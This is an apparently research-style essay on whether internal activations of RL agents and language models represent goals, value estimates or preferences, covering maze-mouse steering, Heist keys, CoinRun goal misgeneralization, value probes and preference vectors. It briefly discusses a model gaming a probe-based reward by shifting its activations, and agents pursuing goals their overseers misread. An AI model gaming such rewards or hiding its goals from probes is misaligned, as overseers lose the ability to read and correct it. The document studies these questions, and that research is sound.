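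Shard theory explains the mouse's mixed behaviour better than the idea that training gave it a single wrong goal. When the cheese was placed within the top-right five-by-five block during training, a mouse that cared only about reaching the block would have scored badly, because it still had to find the cheese there to earn the reward. A shard includes the conditions that activate it, so a shard theorist would naturally call a cheese detector part of the motivation.

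Turner is right that a mechanism for pursuing cheese need not contain any single part that amounts to wanting it, but being part of that mechanism doesn't make something a motive. The yellow pixels in the input image are also part of it, and although moving them redirects the mouse better than editing the channels does, few people would call the pixels a motive.

Grietzer instead said that channels such as 42 and 88 seem to start separate computations, each encouraging the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions, and he called each channel a "perceptual gate" to one of them. This is a good reason to study the channels separately, since an edit to channel 42 affects the mouse in fewer parts of the maze than an edit to channel 55. But if he is right, the channels are percepts, and the pursuit happens in the computations they start.

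The reader accepted that motivation must reduce to simple parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would allow "scalable control". If an agent can make complicated plans, nobody can reliably work out which false belief would make it, say, put the red balls in the blue basket. The reader suggested that changing its values might work better. Turner agreed about beliefs and said the project's main purpose was to understand how training forms motives, rather than to control advanced agents this way.

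So the two sides disagreed more about what to call the network's parts than about how the network works. The name still matters, because it affects what people expect an edit to do. This mouse uses a belief that there is cheese on the left mainly to move toward the cheese, so changing the belief works almost like changing a goal. In an agent that sometimes seeks cheese and sometimes avoids it, the same edit could have opposite effects, depending on which the agent is doing.

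### From seeing cheese to moving

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a 2023 follow-up, examined the last convolutional layer of the same network. Channel 121 in that layer tends to be high when the path to the cheese leads up, and channel 73 when it leads right. In mazes with the cheese outside the top-right block, a high value in channel 121 was a poor predictor of whether the path to the cheese led up, but the mouse still went up 95% of the time. The channel is therefore closer to a command to go up than to a record of where the cheese is.

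The study also placed the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes. Altering channel 121 raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The channel therefore contributes to the mistake of heading for the top right, though many other channels carry similar signals.

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* measured how much the presence of cheese changed each layer of the network as the mouse moved away from it. Early layers responded by about the same amount at any distance. Later layers responded most when the mouse was next to the cheese, and much less once it was about four squares away diagonally, which roughly matches the area in which cheese affects the mouse's moves. So the network starts to treat near and distant cheese differently somewhere after the cheese channels. This difference could reflect a desire for the cheese, but it could also reflect the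 distance to the cheese, the reward the network expects or the move it is about to make.

These studies found a percept halfway through the network and commands near the end, but no unit in between that represents "get cheese" regardless of where the cheese is. Such a unit may not exist, because training only rewarded getting cheese and the pursuit of it could be built into the weights.

### An experiment that would separate the readings

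Mini and colleagues carried out only half of the two-by-two test. They varied the scene, by moving the real cheese or by faking or removing it in the activations, but not the aim, which would have been hard to vary. The network's only input is the current picture, so its aim for any one picture stays the same unless someone edits or retrains the network.

The mouse's mixed behaviour is a partial substitute, because it pursues cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. The cheese channels mark the cheese even in places where the mouse tends to ignore it. A representation of the mouse's current destination would mark the corner in those mazes, so this is good evidence that the channels represent something else.

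A stronger test would need a new agent. Suppose researchers trained a mouse in mazes that contain both cheese and water, with a coloured border around the picture. Under a red border, cheese earns a point. Under a blue border, water earns a point and cheese loses one. They could then look for a channel like channel 55, with a peak at some place in the maze, and add a false peak at an empty square:

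| What the channel represents | Peak under a red border | Peak under a blue border | False peak, red border | False peak, blue border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percept: the cheese is here | At the cheese | At the cheese | Mouse goes there | Mouse avoids it |
| Destination: go here | At the cheese | At the water | Mouse goes there | Mouse goes there |
| Both at once: cheese is here, so come | At the cheese | At the cheese | Mouse goes there | Mouse goes there |

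The original mouse only experienced the equivalent of a red border, under which all three rows are the same. Its channels could be pure percepts or, as in the last row, Millikan's pushmi-pullyu states. The mouse often ignores what the channels mark, which counts somewhat against the second possibility. The new experiment couldn't settle this for the original mouse, because training with two aims might teach an agent to separate seeing cheese from pursuing it.

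One of Langosco and colleagues' 15 existing networks offers an easier control. It was trained with the cheese always in the corner square and, according to Turner, never makes a detour for cheese. If this network also has channels that track the cheese's position, such channels can exist without any pursuit of cheese. If it has none, the comparison is less informative, because a network may not learn to represent information it never needs.

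### Keys that fade from the map

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target?* extended the maze study to an agent with several things to collect. In the game Heist, the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and use each to open a lock before it can reach a gem. The trained agent kept to this order even in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks, where it could have gone straight to the gem. It took the blue key first 93% of the time.

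In the layers that the study examined most closely, this network used the same channels for all the keys and the gem, but with different levels of activation. Activations were strongly negative in the areas the agent still had to visit, and they rose to near zero around each item once the agent collected it. Over one run, the average activation in one channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8.

This could be either a list of the agent's remaining aims or a map of the remaining objects, because a key disappears from the maze when the agent collects it. Researchers could separate the two by leaving a collected key visible in the maze. If its mark stayed, the mark was tracking the visible object. If the mark faded, it was tracking whether the agent had collected the key, which could still be a record of progress rather than an aim.

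The study also set the activations in chosen areas to zero and found that the agent then avoided those areas, whichever object was there. Doing this in 13 of one layer's 32 channels was enough to make the agent avoid the area every time. According to the post, the edit removes the signal that an area is worth visiting. But the edit would have the same effect if it instead removed the object from the network's map.

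A probe identified the agent's current target with 99.3% accuracy, but this doesn't show that the network represents a goal either. Because the order is fixed, the current target is normally the first object in the sequence that is still in the maze. The probe could work just by detecting which objects are left.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent?* trained probes to predict which item an agent would next collect or make in Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The probes were accurate, but no more accurate than control probes trained directly on the agent's observations. Using the first set of probes to steer the agent towards other goals failed.

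Changing the weights worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent to do something else, such as hunting cows, then copied the weights that had changed most back into the original. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to do the new task as well as the retrained copy. This fits the idea that an agent's pursuits can lie in its weights even when no activation represents them. It doesn't show where the original agent's pursuits were, because the retraining may have added new ones.

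One edit to the Heist agent comes closer to changing a goal. When the researcher added 4.8 to every activation in a late convolutional layer, the agent took the green key first in 94% of runs through the cross-shaped maze. The maze was unchanged and the agent could still navigate, so the edit changed which outcome the agent brought about.

The post's own explanation, however, is that activations rise as the agent collects things, so raising them all makes the start of a game resemble a later stage, when the agent already has the blue key. The agent may go for the green key because it falsely registers the blue one as collected. This doesn't explain why subtracting 5.8 sent the agent to the red key in 52% of runs, and the post offers only a guess at the reason.

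A lock could show whether the edit changed the agent's aim or its record of progress. Suppose the green key is behind a blue lock, and the researcher adds the constant at the start. If the edit makes the agent want the green key, the agent should fetch the blue key first, since it knows it doesn't have it. If the edit instead makes the agent register the blue key as already collected, it should go straight to the lock and get stuck there.

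## What does a value head or value probe measure?

An agent's internal map of where cheese or keys are doesn't show how much the agent cares about either. A value estimate, which is high in good situations and low in bad ones, depends on both what the agent wants and what it expects to happen. It may therefore rise because the agent's prospects have improved or because the agent has come to want something else. Researchers have read such estimates from the value heads of game-playing agents and, with probes, from the activations of language models.

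V(s), the discounted reward expected from a state s onwards, depends on how the agent will go on to behave. A training program usually learns V by correcting its own predictions. After each move from a state s to a state s′, it calculates the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward for the move and γ is the discount. It then adjusts V(s) slightly in the direction of δ. When the mouse is five moves from cheese worth 1 point and γ is 0.9, V is 0.66. A step along the expected route gives an error of 0, because 0.9 × 0.73 is also 0.66. If the step reveals a gap in the wall that leaves the mouse one move from the cheese, δ is 0.9 × 1 − 0.66, or 0.24. If the step reveals that the cheese has gone, δ is −0.66.

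### A forecast and a weighting

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, show how an agent can store its expectations separately from what counts as reward. They describe each move by a list of features φ, such as whether it reaches the cheese and whether it reaches the top-right corner. A second list, w, gives each feature a weight. The reward for a move is φ · w, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the products. In the version for states, value is then

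V(s) = ψ(s) · w

where ψ(s), the *successor features*, lists how much of each feature the agent can expect from s onwards, discounted as before.

Ignoring the discount, suppose the mouse ends 80% of its runs at the cheese and 20% at the corner, so ψ is (0.8, 0.2). If only the cheese counts, w is (1, 0) and V is 0.8. If only the corner counts, w is (0, 1) and V is 0.2. A reading that rises from 0.2 to 0.8 could therefore reflect a change of goal, from the corner to the cheese. It could also reflect a change of belief, in which only the cheese ever counted and the mouse's expected chance of reaching it rose from 20% to 80%.

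Barreto and colleagues' agent keeps one forecast for each way of behaving it has learned. When the weights w change, it recalculates the value of every move under each forecast and takes the move with the highest value. If heading for the cheese has the forecast (0.8, 0.2) and heading for the corner has (0.1, 0.9), the weights (1, 0) send the mouse to the cheese and (0, 1) send it to the corner. In an agent built like this, w is a goal, because changing it changes where the agent goes in the same maze. Barreto and colleagues compare w to an animal's taste for food or water, which changes with hunger and thirst, but they note that a weight could also represent how available something is. For example, a mouse that knows the cheese dispenser is empty might have a weight of 0 for cheese even though it wants cheese as much as ever.

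A sudden change in an agent's aim can show whether it stores the two factors separately. *Reward Bases* notes that when the rewards change, an agent with a stored forecast can work out its new values at once, without new experience. The salt-deprived rats behaved as though they could do this, approaching the salt lever the first time it appeared. An agent that stored only the product would have to relearn its values.

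For most networks, nobody has found a separate w, and the researcher who trains a value probe supplies the weighting by choosing the reward it will predict. If the labels give 1 point for cheese, the probe learns to read the first entry of ψ, the chance that the mouse will end up at the cheese. It would learn to read the same number from a mouse that wanted only the corner but usually came across the cheese by accident on the way. Another researcher could label the same runs by whether the mouse reached the corner and train a probe that outputs 0.2 from the same activations.

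The forecast partly reflects the agent's goals, since it predicts what the agent will do. Learning that a mouse will probably go to the cheese is some evidence that it wants cheese. But a researcher could get the same evidence by watching where the mouse goes.

### The value head and the moves in CoinRun

An early experiment showed that a value head can differ greatly from an agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which learned to run right through CoinRun levels instead of collecting the coin. They showed the network 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The value head's output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The value head that Hilton and colleagues studied did respond to coins, so the two networks may have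 assigned credit differently between the coin and the wall.

Next, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. The value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. The agent still ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, whereas an agent that acted to keep the estimate high would have stopped there or come back. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the value head had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the part of the network that chooses moves had learned to go right.

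The value head's output can peak at the wall even if the wall isn't a goal. In training, touching the wall meant that the coin was within reach, and no image showed the far side, so a predictor trained on those images would predict success at the wall and have little basis for predicting anything beyond it. The value head also doesn't have to agree with the output that chooses the agent's moves. PPO, the training method in this experiment, uses the value head only to calculate changes to the weights, so a developer could delete it after training without changing the agent's moves. An overseer who inferred the agent's goal from the value head would have been wrong every time in expecting the agent to stay at the wall.

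When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. With such levels, a value head would also have to distinguish the coin from the wall to predict reward accurately.

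A high value would still be ambiguous, as another of Langosco and colleagues' games shows. The agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It might have come to want keys for themselves, which would be a positive weight in w. Or it might have wanted only chests and wrongly predicted that each extra key would open another one, which would be an error in ψ. A value head whose output rose with every key would fit both explanations.

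### Value units in language models

Language models don't usually come with a value head, so researchers train probes to estimate value instead. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) sets the reward to 1 if a model's final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The value of an unfinished answer is therefore the chance that the model will go on to get the question right. The probe is a small network that reads the activations passed from one layer to the next, and it was trained to keep its TD errors small throughout each answer.

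Xu and colleagues tested the probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher reading to a question the model goes on to answer correctly than to one it goes on to get wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. They then ranked the probe's inputs by the total size of their weights and removed the lowest. The AUC stayed about the same until under 1% of the units in a layer, a few dozen, were left. They call these remaining units *value neurons*.

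A few units are enough for the prediction, but pruning doesn't show that the other 99% lack the information. To test that, researchers would have to remove the chosen units and train a new probe on the rest. As Xu and colleagues note, value is a single number, so a handful of units could in principle carry it.

The value units predict only modestly well. Across four models and two sets of questions, they averaged an AUC of 0.67 at whichever level of pruning worked best, while question length alone averaged 0.62. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model, length predicted better than the value units on both sets, with an AUC of 0.77 against 0.71 on the mathematics problems of MATH500. The value-unit readings came from layers 2 to 4, close to the input, so the probe may depend largely on how hard the question looks. Readings taken after the model had finished its answer predicted better, with AUCs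 mostly above 0.8, though on a different set of problems.

Training on correct answers did not create these units either. Xu and colleagues compared the language model Qwen-2.5-7B with a version that other developers had trained further by reinforcement learning. Judging from their figures, the two models shared about 44% of their top 1% of value units, compared with about 1% expected from random selection.

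### What happens without the value units

Xu and colleagues also set the top 1% of value units to zero, one layer at a time, in a version of the 7-billion-parameter model that normally solves 75.2% of MATH500. Accuracy fell to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tried, and to 1.2% in the worst case. When they zeroed the same number of random units, accuracy was 74.6%. It was 76.4% when they zeroed units selected in the same way as the value units, but with a probe trained to predict the next word instead of the reward.

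To check that the damage was specific, they compared reasoning tasks with questions that ask for a fact:

| Test | Type | Normal accuracy | Value units zeroed in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

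The model could still recall facts, so the edit didn't disable it entirely. But the comparison uses layer 2, where zeroing lowered MATH500 performance the least of the four layers. Reasoning tasks also need longer answers, so small errors have more chances to accumulate. If the damage caused errors in 2% of sentences, a one-sentence answer would avoid them 98% of the time, but a 40-sentence solution would do so only 45% of the time. A better control would be a long task that needs little reasoning, such as copying out a passage.

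The size of the fall is a reason to doubt that these units only estimate success. A model that lost only its sense of how well it was doing might check its work less or give up too early, but it would probably still be able to do some mathematics. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes small sets of "keystone" units whose removal makes language models collapse, while removing the same number of random or large-weight units does much less damage. The reward probe may have picked out units like these.

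Zeroing a unit can also push activations outside their normal range, so a failure may reflect the unusual input to later layers instead of the unit's function (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, 2026). The risk is greatest for the few units in a language model whose activations are far larger than the rest. These large activations are probably not accidental. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that when researchers gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, the large activations appeared again inside that channel.

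Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their value units may overlap with such units, and that probes trained on different sets of answers may not select the same ones. As a partial check, they zeroed units in layer 2 that they had chosen for massive activations, which left MATH500 accuracy at 76.0%. Zeroing another class of outliers in that layer lowered it to 65.8%. These results make the simplest version of the worry less likely, at least in that layer. The researchers call their interventions preliminary, but in their conclusion they say the experiments confirm that the units are tied to reward.

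### "Dopamine" units

Xu and colleagues also looked for TD errors. They named the units that predict these errors *dopamine neurons*, after brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. To measure the errors, they divided each answer into paragraphs, had the model complete it several times from each break, and used the share of correct completions as the value at that point. The TD error is the change in value from one break to the next. They then trained a second probe on the paragraphs where the value rose or fell by more than 0.3.

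In their examples, one unit in layer 5 peaks when the model reaches a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. The correlation between the probe's ranking and the true ranking averaged 0.28 over all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Using the probe to choose among four versions of each paragraph the model wrote still raised accuracy on MATH500, averaged over three models, to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random choice.

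A model's internal state can respond to progress toward a goal the model isn't pursuing, just as someone reading a stranger's proof can notice the step that settles it. Researchers could test for this by giving the model another system's solution and telling it to judge only the spelling. If the unit's activation still peaked at the key step, the unit would be tracking good mathematics in the text, regardless of what the model was trying to do.

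Zeroing the top 20% of value units in earlier layers changed where the layer-5 unit peaked, while zeroing a random 20% of units barely did. Xu and colleagues suggest that the two sets of units form one system. But zeroing a twentieth as many value units had already ruined the smaller model's reasoning, and a unit that tracks the reasoning would probably change with it.

### Building a value axis from a guessing game

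In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in activation space, rather than single units, that tracks how likely a language model's current approach is to achieve its goal. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and gets +1 or −1 for each attempt. At some point the player works out the criterion and from then on meets it on the first try.

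The researchers ran these conversations through a second model, Qwen3-8B, and recorded its activations on the first paragraph after the discovery. If the player writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", success is assured after the dash but not before it. The value axis is the average activation after the criterion is met minus the average before. Any text can be scored by the cosine similarity between its activations and this axis, on a scale from −1 to 1.

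The axis separated "before" from "after" with an AUC above 0.95 for 25 new criteria, so it isn't specific to dashes or any other single criterion. It could still partly represent something else that changes over a sentence, such as having just completed a requirement or being nearer the end. The test on new criteria can't rule this out, because it compares the same two parts of the paragraph. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have captured features specific to the game.

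Other tests applied the axis well outside the game, to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Its readings predicted whether the model would say its answer was correct, with an AUC above 0.75. Solutions in which the model doubled back, with words such as "Wait" or "Actually", had lower readings on average, and the reading dropped sharply just before the model doubled back.

Adding the axis to the activations also changed the model's behaviour. The model was more likely to call its answer correct, backtracked less and wrote code with fewer comments. Subtracting the axis had the opposite effects. Steering didn't just make the model agree more, because when it was asked whether its answer was *incorrect*, adding the axis made it more likely to respond "no". Whatever the axis measures therefore seems to influence whether the model carries on.

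On 225 programming problems, readings were generally higher for a correct solution than for a damaged copy. But replacing all the variable names with single letters lowered the reading more clearly than introducing a bug did. This is odd for an estimate of success, because the renamed program still works. The axis may therefore respond partly to how normal the text looks.

### Preferred words

Jiang and colleagues then changed the model's preferences by training 50 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to pick one favourite word, such as "accordion", from a list. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes the chosen answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. After training, the copies picked their favourite 88% of the time, up from 27%. When placed in the model's reply, the favourite had the highest reading of all the options in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%.

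Changing the preference changed the readings for the same words, as it should if the axis reflects a weighting as well as a forecast. The effect also spread to how the model wrote code. When the researchers told a copy to use its favourite word in variable names, it wrote less explanation in its code, as it had under steering.

A simpler possibility is that the training just made the model more likely to write the favourite word. Another result in the study fits this: fine-tuning the model to imitate answers to science or arithmetic questions raised its readings for new answers of the same kind, even though this training involved no preferences between answers. Researchers could test this by comparing a word the model has learned to prefer with one it has learned to write equally often without preferring it.

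The model doesn't seem to use this axis to choose. The favourite had the highest reading in only about a third of trials, though the trained copies picked it far more often. Training hardly changed the favourite's readings in the user's list of options, as opposed to the model's reply. And when the researchers steered an option's value upwards in the user's text, the original model didn't choose it more often. These results count against the idea that the model reads a value from each option on the list and picks the highest, at least if the value lies along this axis. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis tracks the model's confidence in its own course, not how desirable a word is.

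A second direction did affect the choice. They built it by comparing the paragraph after the player's first +1 with the paragraph that earned it. Steering an option along this direction raised the model's selection rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. They suggest that it represents how good something is, in the sense of how likely it is to win the user's approval. That could be the model's own preference or its belief about what the user wants to hear.

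### A motive, an estimate of success or a sense of difficulty?

Before a model starts to answer a question, its chance of success and the question's difficulty for that model give the same information. If the model gets the question right 30% of the time, the value is 0.3 and the failure rate is 0.7. Xu and colleagues took their main readings at this point, so the readings can't show whether a unit estimates the model's prospects or registers that the question is hard. They predict success only a little better than question length does, so a sense of difficulty is enough to explain them.

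A mistake halfway through an answer makes that attempt less likely to succeed but doesn't make the question harder. The value axis behaves more like an estimate of success than of difficulty here, since its reading differs between correct and damaged solutions to the same problem and falls before the model backtracks. Difficulty also doesn't explain its readings on ordinary requests well. Among tens of thousands of prompts that people had sent to chatbots, some of the lowest readings came from "is Taiwan China?" and an easy request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*. Many of the highest came from requests to extract specific facts from a passage in a fixed format. Success is much better defined for those, so the axis may track whether the model can tell that it has done what was asked.

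The axis doesn't identify a motive, because it gives similar readings for success at different things. Jiang and colleagues built it from 50 criteria so that it would not depend on any one of them. A high reading can therefore suggest that the player's attempt is going well, but it doesn't show whether the player was aiming for a dash or a metaphor. Steering has the same limitation. A model that doubles back after the researchers lower its reading is still trying to solve the same problem.

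*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reaches a similar description by a different method. Its experiments trained language models in mazes whose contents had no obvious good or bad associations, and compared activations on rewarded and punished paths. Steering with the punishment direction made models report negative states, double back excessively, refuse requests and express uncertainty, even when they had not been trained on the maze. The paper interprets this reward-punishment axis as a running estimate of whether the model is succeeding or failing at what it is trying to do. If that is right, a model's position on the axis depends on its goals but doesn't identify them.

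Changing the instructions would test this more directly. Suppose a model is asked to give a convincing wrong answer to a mathematics problem and succeeds. A state that tracks correctness should be low at the end, while one that tracks success at the model's current task should be high. The same method might eventually help identify the task. Jiang and colleagues hope that the value axis could measure a model's goals without relying on what the model says about itself. For that, researchers would need to hold the forecast fixed. With the mouse, they could compare the reading when the cheese is certain, where ψ is (1, 0), with the reading when the corner is certain, where ψ is (0, 1), so that only the two weights are left to compare. The CoinRun experiment, in which the network was shown the end of the level with and without a coin, came close to this. It recovered what the value head gave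 weight to, but the agent's moves followed something else.

### Value probes as critics in training

Developers can use these readings without settling what they measure. Reinforcement learning needs an estimate of the expected reward, and the usual ways of getting one take a lot of compute for language models. PPO trains a separate *critic*, typically another large network, to estimate it. GRPO, a common alternative, samples several answers to each question and averages their rewards. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) replaces both with a linear probe that takes as input the model's own activations at the end of the question and of its reasoning, along with the model's uncertainty about each word. In the paper's tests, the probe was competitive with a full-sized critic and often more accurate.

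Using a probe in this way doesn't teach the model to seek a high reading. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 80% of the time. If the probe correctly estimates the expected reward as 0.8, a right answer counts as +0.2 and a wrong one as −0.8. If the probe reads too high, at 0.9, the same answers count as +0.1 and −0.9. The difference between right and wrong is 1 in both cases, so on average the training favours the same answers, and a good estimate only makes the updates less noisy. This holds only if the estimate doesn't depend on the answer it is compared with. Choi and colleagues therefore have the model answer each question twice and use the activations from one answer to estimate the expected reward for the other.

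Xu and colleagues suggest that their probes could supply reward signals for individual steps in later training. A model rewarded for the probe's reading could earn reward by changing its activations, whether or not its answers improved. Training would then select partly for the reading, which originally served only as a measure of success.

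## Do language models represent what they prefer, apart from what they describe?

A model can represent an ice cream as cold, which is a description, or as good, which is an evaluation. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, use this example to explain their search inside two language models for a state that represents how favourable something is to the model in its present context. Such a state is hard to isolate because states that only describe something often predict the model's choices too. If a model turns down every request for ransomware, a state that only represents whether a request is for ransomware will predict those refusals perfectly.

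### From choices to utilities

Gilg and colleagues first needed a number for how much a model prefers each task. They adapted a method from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, who asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders, because the order can affect the answer. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, assuming that it fluctuates around an average μ with variance σ²:

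P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average utility of 2, the other option has an average utility of 1, and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose x 84% of the time.

If a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, no set of utilities fits its choices well. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have developed value systems. Their results show that the models have preferences in the behavioural sense, meaning that their choices follow consistent rankings, but not whether the network stores anything like a utility or works out each choice from a description of the options.

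Gilg and colleagues had the model choose which of two tasks to carry out. Their 6,000 tasks included real chatbot requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. After fitting the utilities, they showed the model one task at a time, recorded its activations x at the marker that ends the user's message, and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility:

μ̂ = w · x + b

They call the direction that the weights w define in activation space the *preference vector*. To count it as evaluative, they require that it predict the model's preferences across tasks and contexts, that its reading for a task change when the model's preference for that task changes, and that steering along it change the model's choices.

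### Predicting choices from more than content

In Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of tasks outside its training data, and at 0.83 when that data included no tasks on the same topic. In Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model from Alibaba, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.87.

Gilg and colleagues tested how much of this accuracy a description of the task could explain. They trained another probe to predict the same utilities from the output of a *text encoder*, a network that converts a text into a list of numbers summarising its content. The encoder reads tasks but never chooses between them. If its probe had predicted Gemma's choices equally well, there would be no reason to think that Gemma's activations held anything beyond a description. The probes on Gemma and Qwen both did better than the encoder's probe, and the gap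 was wider on unseen topics.

This is the study's key control, but it is imperfect. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder's probe may pick up some evaluation, since they trained it to predict utilities. The gap could also arise because Gemma's activations represent descriptive properties that the encoder's don't, such as how hard a task is for Gemma.

In another check, the researchers removed the preference vector's direction from Gemma's activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics but much worse on unseen ones. Several directions can therefore predict utilities, probably by tracking the topic (such as "this is mathematics"), but only the original one generalised well.

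### A probe that fell from 95% to 65%

High accuracy can also come from a faulty test. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained small networks to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. The networks used the activations of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that runs its layers four times for every token. Kirin reported 95.2% accuracy for one of these networks in the first version of the paper, but 64.7% for the same network in the third version. Guessing would get 50%.

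In the original test, the preferred reply always came first, and the network had learned to favour whichever reply came first. When Kirin reran the test with the preferred reply second, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%. The corrected figure averages the network's scores over both orders.

A linear probe's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 61.5% for a different reason. Each pair of replies had supplied two rows of data: the difference between the replies' activations, and the same numbers with opposite signs. Kirin had split the data by row, so the probe could be trained on one row of a pair and tested on the other. A linear probe that has memorised the first row automatically gets the second right.

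The second version of the paper had the opposite problem. It cut off the ends of long conversations, where the two replies differ, so about 8% of the test pairs became identical and counted as errors.

Gilg and colleagues guarded against the first two faults. They randomised the order of the tasks when measuring utilities, and they tested the probe on separate tasks from an independent run. The probe also reads one task at a time, so it cannot use their order.

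A more important difference here is that Kirin's labels, unlike theirs, record which reply a person preferred. Even a perfect probe would show only that Ouro's activations carry information about human preferences, which the model could represent without sharing.

### The same task under an evil persona

To change Gemma's preferences while keeping the task fixed, Gilg and colleagues told it to play Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty. They had 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. For each task, they inserted a reply that carried out the request and read the preference vector at the end of that reply. The table gives the average score for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones:

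| Probe | Default Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector in Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the preference vector scored the harmful tasks higher. The tasks and replies were the same in both conditions, so a fixed description of them can't explain this reversal. The encoder still scored the harmful tasks lower, even though it summarized the whole conversation, including the persona prompt.

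However, the encoder moved about two thirds of the way to zero. In a separate test with instructions to lie, it reversed its ranking of true and false statements, so it can track some changes of role, and a better encoder might also track this one.

The reversal also appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, where Gilg and colleagues had trained the probe, the difference shrank, but harmful tasks still scored lower on the vector than harmless ones, even though Gemma was about to answer as the evil persona. In Qwen, harmful tasks scored lower at both points. The later reversal in Gemma may partly reflect how well the finished reply suits the character.

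Smaller changes in preference gave more consistent results. When the prompt included a sentence like "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", changes in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. The correlation was still 0.86 when the subject appeared in an unrelated kind of task, such as a mathematics problem about cheese. In another test, the researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography and compared the changes in score across 50 tasks. The task matching that sentence had the largest change in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma.

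These experiments resemble the half of the two-by-two test that varies the aim, but they change the persona instead of hunger. However, "you adore cheese" is also a fact stated in the prompt. A state that represents whether a task suits the described character would change in the same way without being a preference. Researchers could check this by attributing the taste to someone else, as in "the user's brother adores cheese". If tasks about cheese still scored higher, the vector would be tracking any taste the prompt mentions.

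### Steering the choice

For the third condition, Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma two tasks, added the preference vector to the activations over one task's words and subtracted it over the other's. Changing the vector's strength from −6% to +6% of the average activation size raised the probability that Gemma chose the first of these tasks from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless.

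By contrast, steering an option along Jiang and colleagues' value axis did not make Qwen3-8B choose it more often. The preference vector therefore seems closer than the value axis to whatever ranks the options. But the two studies used different models, and the preference vector hardly steered Qwen-3.5-122B either. In a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks, steering at 5% strength shifted the larger Qwen model's choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, although the probe's predictions were more accurate in Qwen. Much stronger steering shifted Qwen's choices by no more than 17 points. The difference between the two studies' results may therefore be partly due to the models.

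Gemma doesn't need the vector to choose. Removing the vector's direction from the activations left 98–99% of choices unchanged, and removing a random direction changed more choices than that. The researchers suggest that the model spreads the computation over many directions. If so, the vector can effectively control the choice but may not be what normally determines it.

The researchers used patching to test what the network represents just before it answers. They showed Gemma the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of one prompt into the other. In one set of prompts, this switched the choice to the other task about 84% of the time. When they copied the activations into a prompt with two unrelated tasks, the choice still switched about 31% of the time. The activations therefore seem to encode partly a command, such as "pick the second one", and partly something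 about the task itself.

### Liking, agreeing or obeying?

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. Gilg and colleagues present this as evidence that the vector generalises. A model trained to be honest may well prefer saying true things, but the vector might instead track agreement.

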